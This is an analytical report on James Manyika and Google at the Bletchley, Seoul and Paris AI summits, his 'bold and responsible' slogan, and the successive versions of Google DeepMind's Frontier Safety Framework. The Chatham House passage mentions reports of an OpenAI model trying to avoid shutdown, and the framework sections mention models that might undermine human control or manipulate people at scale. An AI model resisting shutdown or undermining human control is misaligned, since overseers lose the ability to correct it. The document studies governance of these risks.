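# James Manyika and Google at the AI Summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

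## The three summits and who spoke for Google

Between November 2023 and February 2025, governments held three international summits on artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. The first dealt mainly with the dangers of the most capable AI systems. By the third, the focus had shifted to investment and economic growth. Google took part in all three. James Manyika, a senior vice president who oversees much of the company's research and its work on technology and society, was one of its main public voices on AI in those years. He appears in the summit records less often than that role would suggest, because several people spoke for Google and they varied from summit to summit.

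### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. About 150 people came, including heads of government, ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Participants identified misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing concerns.

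The main diplomatic result was the Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that frontier AI carries serious risks and that they should study and manage those risks together. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan for testing new models before release. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

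South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it a "mini summit". Heads of government met by video on the first day. Digital ministers met in person on the second, while South Korea's foreign ministry ran a parallel forum. Sixteen companies, including Google, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises on managing severe risks. Ten countries and the European Union declared that they would link their AI safety institutes in a network.

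France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. President Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission launched a €200 billion investment plan. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Fifty-eight countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain, the host of the first summit, refused to sign.

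This change reflected a disagreement about what such meetings are for. One view, here called the safety agenda, is that summits should first deal with severe risks from frontier AI through testing, thresholds and oversight. The other, the opportunity agenda, is that they should first promote investment in AI, its adoption and wide access to it. Few participants held only one of these views, and the shift from the first to the second was more gradual than the summits' names suggest. At Bletchley, ministers spent part of the second day discussing what AI could do for cancer diagnosis, fraud detection and food supply, according to the UK government's summary of the roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). In Seoul, the hosts put "innovation" and "inclusivity" on the agenda beside safety, and the leaders signed the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024, cited here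 from the Japanese foreign ministry's copy).

Critics complained that the wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, and CSIS thought the complaint had some merit. French officials had by then told the think tank that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. Within Google, the clearest statement on the question came from Tom Lue, general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He published *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* on the eve of the May 2024 meeting, while the hosts were broadening the agenda. Lue (2024) argued for "a unique focus on frontier safety", so that the summits would complement other international efforts and not duplicate them.

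### Manyika's route to Google

Manyika trained as an AI researcher long before the field was fashionable. He studied engineering at the University of Zimbabwe, then earned a master's degree in mathematics and computer science and a doctorate in AI and robotics at Oxford. According to Gerrit De Vynck's 2023 profile in The Washington Post, his thesis was about using AI to manage input from different sensors on a vehicle. He was already interested in neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, but his advisers warned him not to mention them if he wanted to be taken seriously. The thesis helped him get a visiting post at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where he worked on the Pathfinder mission that landed a rover on Mars.

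He then spent more than two decades at the consultancy McKinsey, including 13 years leading its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute. There he wrote about productivity, automation and the future of work. These subjects are central to the opportunity agenda, which concerns how quickly firms and countries adopt a technology and who gains when they do. His doctorate was in AI, so he could speak to both audiences.

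Google hired him in 2022 as its first head of technology and society, reporting to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. De Vynck called the job "part ambassador and part internal strategist". Manyika took Google's message to academics, think tanks, journalists and officials, and explained to Google's executives how their technology was affecting the outside world. That December he spoke at a Fortune conference about accelerating breakthroughs and an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

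In April 2023 Google expanded Manyika's job. It put its core AI research under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and gave Manyika the rest of the research division, including its work on climate, health care, privacy, quantum computing and AI responsibility. Hassabis's laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the company's frontier models, so it would mostly be responsible for carrying out any summit promise to test those models or hold one back. Manyika had a broader and more public role, but he did not run the laboratory that the safety agenda mainly concerned.

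### Who represented Google at each summit

The British government published lists of organisations for Bletchley and Seoul, without the names of the people they sent. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, has separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind. *Safety Testing* (2023), the government's statement on model testing from the second day, also lists them separately among the "industry leaders". The separate entries suggest that the parent company and the laboratory each had its own representative, and a photograph supports this.

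On 2 November the photographer Leon Neal took the official group picture. His caption for Getty Images, *AI Safety Summit* (Neal, 2023), places "Google's James Manyika" in the rows behind the heads of government and lists Hassabis separately, for Google DeepMind. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta were in the same rows. Neal's caption for a picture distributed by the news agency AFP has the same names in the same order, with the same misspellings of Mistral and Microsoft. The two captions therefore count as one piece of evidence, though a good one, since Neal was there. The researcher Gina Neff separately places Manyika in London that week. She went to a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters on 31 October, the night before the summit opened. Her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) mentions speeches there by Manyika and by Michelle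 Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, but does not report what they said.

Manyika's role inside the summit is harder to establish. The National (2023) reported beforehand that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would lead two sessions on the second day, one for a small group of governments and international bodies and one with leading AI companies. Manyika probably represented Google in the companies' session, because the testing statement listed Google on its own line and he is the only person in the picture whom Neal identified with Google rather than Google DeepMind. This is an inference from which organisations had seats, and nobody has published a list of the people who took part. Hassabis was the Google executive whose remarks reached the press. DailyAI's *Round up of day two of the UK's AI Safety Summit* quoted him as an industry voice in support of the day's agreement.

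The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists Google and Google DeepMind as a single participant. Before the meeting, a company spokesperson would confirm only that "representatives from Google/Google DeepMind" would take part, according to PYMNTS's *Google Confirms It Will Join Global Experts at AI Safety Summit*. Lue was the named person who spoke for the company. He wrote the statement on the eve of the meeting and supplied Google's comment for the press release on the companies' promises, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Microsoft and Meta supplied comments from Smith and Clegg, who had both stood near Manyika in the Bletchley photograph. Google instead used the laboratory's lawyer, which makes sense if the laboratory was mainly responsible for keeping the promises.

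Google and 13 other companies also signed a second, more general document in Seoul, the AI Business Pledge. *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (The Korea Times, 2024), a report on the forum where they announced the pledge, quotes the chairman of Samsung at length and names nobody from Google. A few companies reported by video to the leaders' session on what they had done since Bletchley, but the published programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), does not identify them.

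There is therefore a record that Manyika attended Bletchley, but not of anything he said in its sessions. No record places him at Seoul, in person or by video, though he may have joined the video session without it being documented. An Associated Press report in Medicine Hat News (2024) noted that Seoul generally drew less senior people from governments and companies, so his absence would have been unremarkable.

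In Paris, Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the company's speech, and Manyika and Hassabis gave a joint interview to Bloomberg. Paris is the only one of the three summits for which Manyika's own words are on record, so his views at the time of the other two have to come from what he said and wrote elsewhere.

### The United Nations post and the problem of two roles

Manyika also had a UN role when he arrived at Bletchley. The week before, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI and named him co-chair with Carme Artigas, the Spanish government's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Guterres said in his speech at Bletchley that the 38-member body would first look at ways of governing technology that had worked in the past and ask which of them might suit AI. Nover (2023), in *The UN takes on AI*, reported that a preliminary report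 would follow within weeks and a final one in 2024. The summit's participants welcomed the new body and its planned recommendations on international governance. Manyika was by then also vice chair of the committee that advises the White House on AI.

Such appointments raise a worry about conflict of interest, even if everyone acts in good faith, because an executive who helps to write advice on regulation works for a company that the regulation would bind. At Bletchley, participants had suggested turning voluntary commitments into law and making developers prove a model safe before they release it. They had also argued over whether openly released models are a danger or a benefit. Decisions on any of these questions would change costs for Google or its competitors. A co-chair usually has more say than an ordinary member over what a committee discusses and how its report reads, and carrying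 Google's message to governments was part of Manyika's job. Tamara Kneese, of the research institute Data & Society, complained in the De Vynck profile that large technology companies were asking for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight".

The case for including executives is that they understand frontier models and control access to them. In November 2023 governments had very little capacity to examine these models themselves. Britain was launching its institute that week, and the testing plan depended on companies giving outsiders access to unreleased models. The UN was in an even weaker position. Nover pointed out that it has long experience with nuclear and chemical weapons but much less authority over software. The body could only make recommendations. Without the developers' input, its advice might have been impractical, and they could have ignored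 it.

Its membership also offered some protection. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, but also Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation, whose research includes critical audits of AI models and datasets, and Nighat Dad, who runs a digital rights organisation in Pakistan. Officials from Brazil, Kenya and Singapore were also members.

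These arguments justify a seat on the body better than they justify chairing it. A committee can get technical knowledge from its ordinary members, or from written evidence, without asking a company executive to lead the work. The best defence of Manyika's position was that he shared it with Artigas, a serving government official. That defence weakened with time, because the UN's membership list gives Artigas as a former secretary of state, while Manyika is still a senior vice president of Google.

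## Manyika's claim that AI development can be both bold and responsible

Manyika spent much of 2023 explaining Google's promise to be "bold and responsible" with AI, meaning that it would pursue the benefits quickly while managing the risks. According to De Vynck, he used the phrase in every interview, talk and blog post. He claimed that the two aims support each other. If they do, much of the dispute between the safety and opportunity agendas goes away, because nobody has to choose between them.

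### How the phrase changed

De Vynck traced the phrase to months of discussion in a small group that included Manyika, Pichai, Hassabis, Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, and Marian Croak, its vice president for responsible AI. All five signed a public letter on 16 January 2023, about seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In that letter, *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, Manyika, Dean and colleagues (2023) wrote of developing AI "boldly and responsibly". The editor's note to a shorter version on Google's blog has the wording the company went on to use, "bold and responsible". The phrase soon appeared in Google's quarterly financial reports. Fortune (2023) reported that Pichai was still using it in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, when Google launched its Gemini models.

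Manyika first discussed a possible conflict between the two aims, which the January letter had left out, on 10 May 2023, the day he spoke at Google's developer conference in Mountain View, California. In a blog post, *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, Manyika (2023) admitted a "natural tension" between them and argued that Google could use it productively. His example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lip movements. It could help students follow lectures, but the same technology can produce deepfakes, so Google gave access only to authorised partners, which meant that a useful product reached few people.

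That September, a few weeks before Bletchley, he spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. In the recording, Ask More of AI's *Reskilling the World for AI feat. Google's James Manyika*, he said that the phrase might sound like a contradiction but was not one, and that "we have to embrace that tension". This is consistent with the blog post. Two aims can be in tension, for example by competing for the same staff and time, without contradicting each other.

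Manyika put it differently in February 2026, at an event in New Delhi organised by the broadcaster NDTV and separate from the governments' summit in India. When an interviewer asked him about the trade-off between being bold and being responsible, he replied, "We actually don't see these as different," according to NDTV's *Need To Be Bold And Responsible*. He said Google should not trade away ambitions that would benefit people, and that it also had to think about "the responsibility side".

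This was a spoken answer in a short news report, and he may have meant only that both aims matter. Three months later, in *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he told Platformer that people should be "comfortable enough to hold both things in mind", which suggests that he still saw them as two aims. But in 2023 he had volunteered an example of what Google had given up to be responsible, and in the New Delhi remarks that NDTV published he did not mention giving anything up.

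### The argument from public trust

Manyika has never set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but his statements fit together as one:

1. AI can bring very large benefits.
2. It also carries real risks.
3. AI will deliver its benefits over the long term only if the public trusts it.
4. The public will trust it only if developers act responsibly from the start.
5. So a developer that wants to be bold over the long term has to be responsible too.

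Manyika has offered the most evidence for the benefits. His favourite example is Google's flood forecasting, which covered 20 countries and 350 million people in May 2023, and 150 countries with more than 2 billion people by May 2026. Another is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He put its users at 1.3 million biologists in September 2023 and as many as 3.5 million researchers in 2026. These figures measure reach, and are little evidence of how many lives the alerts saved or how many drugs came out of the protein research. Both systems are also specialised. Google could send flood alerts to the whole world without releasing its most capable chatbot, so the examples make a good case for AI in general and a weaker one for releasing frontier models quickly. Manyika acknowledged to Platformer in 2026 that the productivity gains had yet to appear in the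 wider economy.

He has admitted risks just as readily. The January 2023 letter lists nine ways they arise, including systems that do not work as intended and harm in labour markets. At Dreamforce he sorted risks into three groups: bad outputs, such as false or biased answers; misuse; and knock-on effects on jobs, education and copyright.

Manyika's argument depends most on the link between trust and success, but he has offered the least support for it. In the letter, he and his colleagues simply asserted that it was "critical that we collectively earn public trust". Without that link, a company must weigh boldness and responsibility against each other, and his conclusion does not follow.

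Google's own history is awkward for this premise because it suggests that a company can launch an AI product carelessly without losing its users. In 2024 Google added an unpolished AI feature to its search engine, and the feature advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Two years later its chatbot, Gemini, had 900 million regular users, more than double the number a year earlier, and many in Silicon Valley thought Google could win the AI race, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

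A defender of Manyika could reply that those mistakes were embarrassing but mostly harmless, and that a disaster would be different. People also use products they do not trust. Platformer's interviewer, Casey Newton, pointed out that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, and opposition on that scale could slow the whole industry.

I think the better objection is in the word "collectively".

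Companies that build AI largely share the public's trust in it. A careful company bears all the losses from its own delay, while its rivals enjoy part of the trust it earns. A careless company keeps the customers it wins, even though it damages the whole industry's reputation. The premise may therefore hold for the industry but not for any single firm. Rules that bind every developer would solve this problem, and Manyika has long said that he wants some. According to Robison, he told the Fortune conference in December 2022 that "many of us embrace regulation". His argument is a better case for regulation than a reason to expect restraint from any one company.

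### An urgent model and unfinished tests

Much of what Manyika counts as responsibility is research. He has cited watermarks for AI-generated images, automated tests that use one language model to attack another, and a scale of skin tones, developed with researchers at Harvard, that helps image software recognise darker faces. Boldness and responsibility hardly compete in these cases, because the safety work is also an invention, but they do compete when the safe course is to wait.

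The January 2023 letter by Manyika and colleagues offers some guidance for a company whose rivals have already released their models while its own new model is only halfway through safety testing. They listed releasing AI "too early or with insufficient testing" among the risks, and wrote that Google's AI Principles, its 2018 rules for developing the technology, put safety above business considerations. Both statements suggest that the company should wait. But they also wanted to work in ways that "don't slow down innovation", and they did not say which aim should take priority when a test takes another three months.

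In *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI*, an interview published by the American business programme Marketplace on 12 May 2023, Manyika said Google asks itself whether it should release a product and whether it has done everything it can to make the product safe. These questions are sensible, but they include no threshold for release, so two executives could both call themselves bold and responsible even if one released a model and the other held it back.

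Google had faced a similar choice the winter before. In November 2022 Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that letting people mass-produce AI content without controls would not be responsible "at this stage". OpenAI released ChatGPT four weeks later, according to Fortune (2023), and by March Google had launched its own chatbot, Bard. Manyika told De Vynck that Google ran Bard on an older model it had trained and adjusted more, and that it had held back a more powerful but unproven one. Google also labelled Bard an "experiment", but the chatbot still often made things up.

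Bard and Universal Translator suggest that being "bold and responsible" means, in practice, releasing a weaker version of a product or releasing it to fewer people. That compromise is reasonable where it is available, but it helps less when only the company's strongest model can match a rival's. In 2025, the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether Google had kept its safety promises.

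In Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (15 May 2023), Meghan McCarty Carino asked Manyika whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was conducive to responsibility. "I don't know about race," he answered. He said Google was moving at a pace that "feels about right to us" and would correct its course as it learned. He added that half the world thought Google too slow and the other half too fast, which he called a "healthy tension".

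Complaints from both sides do not show that the pace is right, since a large company would get them at almost any pace. Correcting course later works well for false answers and clumsy features, which a company can fix or withdraw, but poorly for harm that nobody can undo. Manyika never said whether competition makes responsible behaviour harder.

### Slogan or contradiction

De Vynck's profile contains two different objections. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, thought the phrase was empty. "What does it mean honestly?" she asked. "It just sounds like a slogan." Kneese, of Data & Society, thought that boldness conflicted with responsibility because Bard was already causing harm. Futurism later called Manyika's stance "convenient and ultimately meaningless" because it was compatible with almost any outcome, though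 its article relied on the profile and added no reporting.

The profile does not show Manyika answering either critic by name. He came closest when he said that "bold" "doesn't mean hurry up", and that to him it meant benefiting everybody, doing useful things and pushing the frontiers. This answers Kneese's objection fairly well, because a company that is in no hurry has less reason to cut corners. But it makes Johnson's harder to answer, because hardly anyone opposes doing useful things, and if boldness has nothing to do with speed, it is unclear what the "natural tension" was.

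Manyika used the phrase "bold and responsible" to reject both a general halt to AI development and the unrestricted release of a tool such as Universal Translator. Nearly every decision a large AI company faces lies between those two options.

### Why he signed the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, 20 days after Manyika's blog post, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement. The statement, quoted in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Manyika as a signatory under "AI Scientists", with his Google title. Hassabis and Croak, who had signed the January letter with him, also signed the statement.

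Neither that letter nor his May blog post mentions extinction. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted how odd it was that the signatories were warning about a technology they were building. But the sentence they signed is modest. It contains no probability, no date and no demand that anyone stop, so a signatory could keep working on larger models without breaking any promise.

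Manyika does not seem to have explained his signature publicly at the time. He came closest in December 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits, in a conversation with the journalist Gillian Tett at the London think tank Chatham House. The transcript is his fullest account of AI risk from that period. He began with the groups he had used at Dreamforce, adding that misuse could come from "two people in a garage", terrorists, companies or governments. He discussed loss of control only because an audience member asked about reports that an OpenAI model had tried to avoid being shut down.

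He said he did not think AI was "anywhere close to anything like that". He added, though, that if there was even a 0.0001% chance, researchers should be working on the problem now. He appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a grave danger. This is probably why he signed. Someone can be optimistic about AI and think a catastrophe very unlikely, but still want people to work on preventing it.

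A chance of 0.0001% is one in a million, which for eight billion people comes to an expected 8,000 deaths, not counting future generations. That would justify a serious research programme, but it would hardly put AI beside pandemics, when COVID-19 alone killed millions. Manyika seems to have picked the figure to illustrate "any tiny chance" and not as an estimate, so his signature makes more sense if he thought the true risk was higher or unknown. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who also signed, treated the risk as unknown when Fortune (2026) asked her for the odds. "It's not zero," she said, and anything more would be guessing.

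Manyika also used a mild version of the principle, asking only that people work on the danger while development continued. A stricter version, which some participants at Bletchley had suggested, would require developers to show that a model was safe before going ahead. Manyika's position fits his response to the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He told Marketplace that he shared many of the signatories' concerns but was not convinced that a pause would address them.

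Manyika takes the same approach to regulation. An audience member at Chatham House asked whether anyone could believe technology executives who said they wanted more of it. Manyika replied that he could not speak for the whole industry, but that Google considered AI "too important not to regulate, and, also, too important not to regulate well". He said good rules would limit the harms and also make room for the benefits, and he counted failing to use AI as a harm too. He did not name a rule that Google would accept against its own interests, which would have been the most convincing answer.

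He gave nearly the same reply in New Delhi in February 2026, when NDTV asked him about the warnings of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell had said that only a Chernobyl-scale disaster would push world leaders to act on AI safety. Manyika called the issues "very important" and said regulation should deal with the risks but "not limit possibilities". Both men had signed the 2023 statement and agreed that the danger deserved attention, but the statement left open how much progress anyone should give up to reduce it.

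## What Google promised on safety and what it did

Google's safety promises at the summits were public and voluntary. Breaking them carried no legal penalty, though it could damage the company's reputation or provoke a stricter law. Such promises are still useful if they are worded precisely enough for outsiders to check whether the company kept them. The text Google agreed to in Seoul was far more precise than the one it agreed to at Bletchley.

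### Testing at Bletchley Park

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked Google DeepMind to describe its safety practices in seven areas. Google DeepMind (2023) published its answer on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Much of the answer described existing procedures, such as a council of senior staff that recommended whether risky projects should go ahead.

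The laboratory outlined a system of risk categories for future models. Staff would place a model in a category before training by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would check that it was not doing much better than predicted. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category, which an expert committee could relax if the tests justified it.

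The plan was sensible, but the laboratory was only "exploring" it and thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need it. The laboratory did not name any capability that would lead it to hold back a model. It also wrote that deciding when a model is "safe enough" to release is a value judgement "that needs to be taken in a legitimate way", which suggests that a company should not make the decision alone.

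Donelan chaired a discussion of such policies on the summit's first day. According to the UK government summary, the work had to be in place in "months, not years", and company policies were "just the baseline" and no replacement for regulation.

The next day Google and Google DeepMind joined the statement on testing new models. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaboration, "acknowledged" that developers have a responsibility to test their models, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The UK government text includes the view that models should be tested both before and after release, but it does not commit any company to hand over a model or to wait for the results before releasing one.

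Many people understood the companies to have promised more. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. It also cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Whatever the companies said at the summit, a developer could withhold its next model from the institute without breaking the published statement.

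### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are much more specific. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Google and the other signatories promised to:

1. Assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models are.
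3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, if no safeguard can bring the risk back below it, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the Paris summit.

They also promised to give staff the responsibility and resources to do this, to be open with the public about how they were doing it, and to explain what part outsiders played.

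The promise to stop was new, since the Bletchley statement contained nothing like it. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. A company can also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them.

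Only the framework had a deadline, which Google met and many other companies missed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories, so ten months after the Paris summit, six signatories had still published nothing that METR counted.

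### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. The rules centre on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protective measures. To set a level, staff identify the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so.

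Google DeepMind (2024) began with seven levels, covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research itself. A model would reach one of the biological levels, for example, if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The laboratory aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, and after every three months of fine-tuning. These "early warning" tests were meant to identify a model while it was still some way below a level, leaving time to prepare.

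The framework has two kinds of safeguard. Security measures prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them may be able to remove the model's other protections. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, stop users from misusing a model that Google has released.

If a model triggered a warning before suitable safeguards were ready, the laboratory wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. This comes close to the Seoul promise to stop, but the second option allowed the laboratory to continue. The first version also did not specify which safeguards each level required. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called the framework "exploratory" and set a goal of having it fully working by early 2025. A critic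 on the Effective Altruism Forum published a post titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

### Three revisions

Google published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit. It recommended a security level for each capability level and added a first approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. If a model reached a critical capability level for misuse, staff would also have to write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they had reduced the risk enough, and an internal body would have to approve the safety case before the model's general release.

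Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists Manyika among 33 people thanked for "substantial contributions" to this version, but does not describe what he contributed. Hassabis and Lue were among those who led the work.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was more detailed than its predecessor, but its commitment to stop was weaker. Google wrote that the response to a model without adequate safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". It also warned that its adoption of the rules "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The reason was that Google's precautions do much less for public safety if a rival leaves an equally dangerous model unprotected. But the Seoul promise to stop does not depend on what competitors do.

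In Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, Google dropped the warning about other developers and the sentence about putting a model on hold. The change matters less for releases than for development, because a model that has reached a critical capability level still needs an approved safety case before any external deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) allows staff to continue developing a model without deployment safeguards after it has reached a critical capability level for misuse, provided they judge its security adequate. That is defensible for a model kept inside the company, but it weakens the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot control.

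Google also began to consider rivals' behaviour when judging its own releases. It reasoned that if similar models are already available with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". This is often true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

Some thresholds also became harder to check. In 2024 a model would reach one of the AI research levels if it could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0's example was a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. Version 3.0 has no number, and a model reaches the level only once someone has already used it to make progress substantially faster. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The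 new wording may well describe the danger better, but the Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a number makes that easier for outsiders.

The same version added a critical capability level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that might speed up AI research.

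Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, tightened several rules. Version 3.0 had promised a capability assessment "for" a new frontier model's first external deployment. Google now promises one "prior to" that deployment, but can skip it for low-risk releases such as a trial with a few trusted testers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also introduced "tracked capability levels", which catch significant but not severe risks earlier, and raised the recommended security for models that reach a misuse level.

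A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, judged the changes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* an improvement overall. The reviewer's main complaint was that Google still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The framework's new governance section is one paragraph long and does not specify who can block a release or what happens when staff disagree.

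### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, ten months after Seoul, and said it beat rival systems by "meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card, the document that describes a model's uses, limits and test results. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish the card when the model was ready for full production. But according to TIME, Google had by then opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

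Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results. In that document, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from about 60 British parliamentarians. They accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" and of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

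A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those from Seoul. The spokesperson said that testers including the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had checked the model. Google also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It acknowledged that the British institute had received the model only after its release.

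The lawmakers relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the commitments, in which companies promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders help assess their models' risks. Their charge largely holds here. For five months Google did not tell the public whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked. The phrase "third-party external testers" hardly explains any government's role.

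Google can argue that it kept to the letter of the promise, because the paragraph has no deadline and does not require companies to name their testers for each model. But if a company can wait until lawmakers complain, the promise is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a new model.

Other parts of the charge are weaker. The letter cited Google's promise to assess models before deployment but gave no evidence that Google had broken it, and Doshi had said the tests came first. The companies had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google did not break the Seoul commitments by sending the model to the British institute after release. This did fall short of the testing before release that participants had called for at Bletchley. The commitments also set no deadline for reporting a model's capabilities and limits. The evidence shows a failure to report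 on testing, rather than the insufficient testing that Manyika and his colleagues had warned about in January 2023. That is less serious, but it still made it hard for outsiders to know how well Google had tested the model.

Under version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, Google required an approved safety case only before "general availability", which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could therefore have released a dangerous model to the public as "experimental" before anyone had approved its safety case. The gap did not affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's tests had not found a dangerous level of capability in it.

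Less than a month after the letter, version 3.0 closed most of that gap by extending the requirement to external deployments in general. Google did not say it was responding to the lawmakers. The new version still had no timetable for publishing safety reports or promise to name outside testers.

Google's competitors were often no better. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Meta had published a similarly thin model card for Llama 4 and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. According to TIME, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. He wanted "real regulation" to replace company pledges, but the British government had reportedly delayed its plans for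 an AI law.

### The White House accord of 2026

Google made its next major safety promises to the American government on 29 September 2026, when it and five other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

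The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. These promises are also voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described them as part of a self-regulatory approach, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering giving them legal force.

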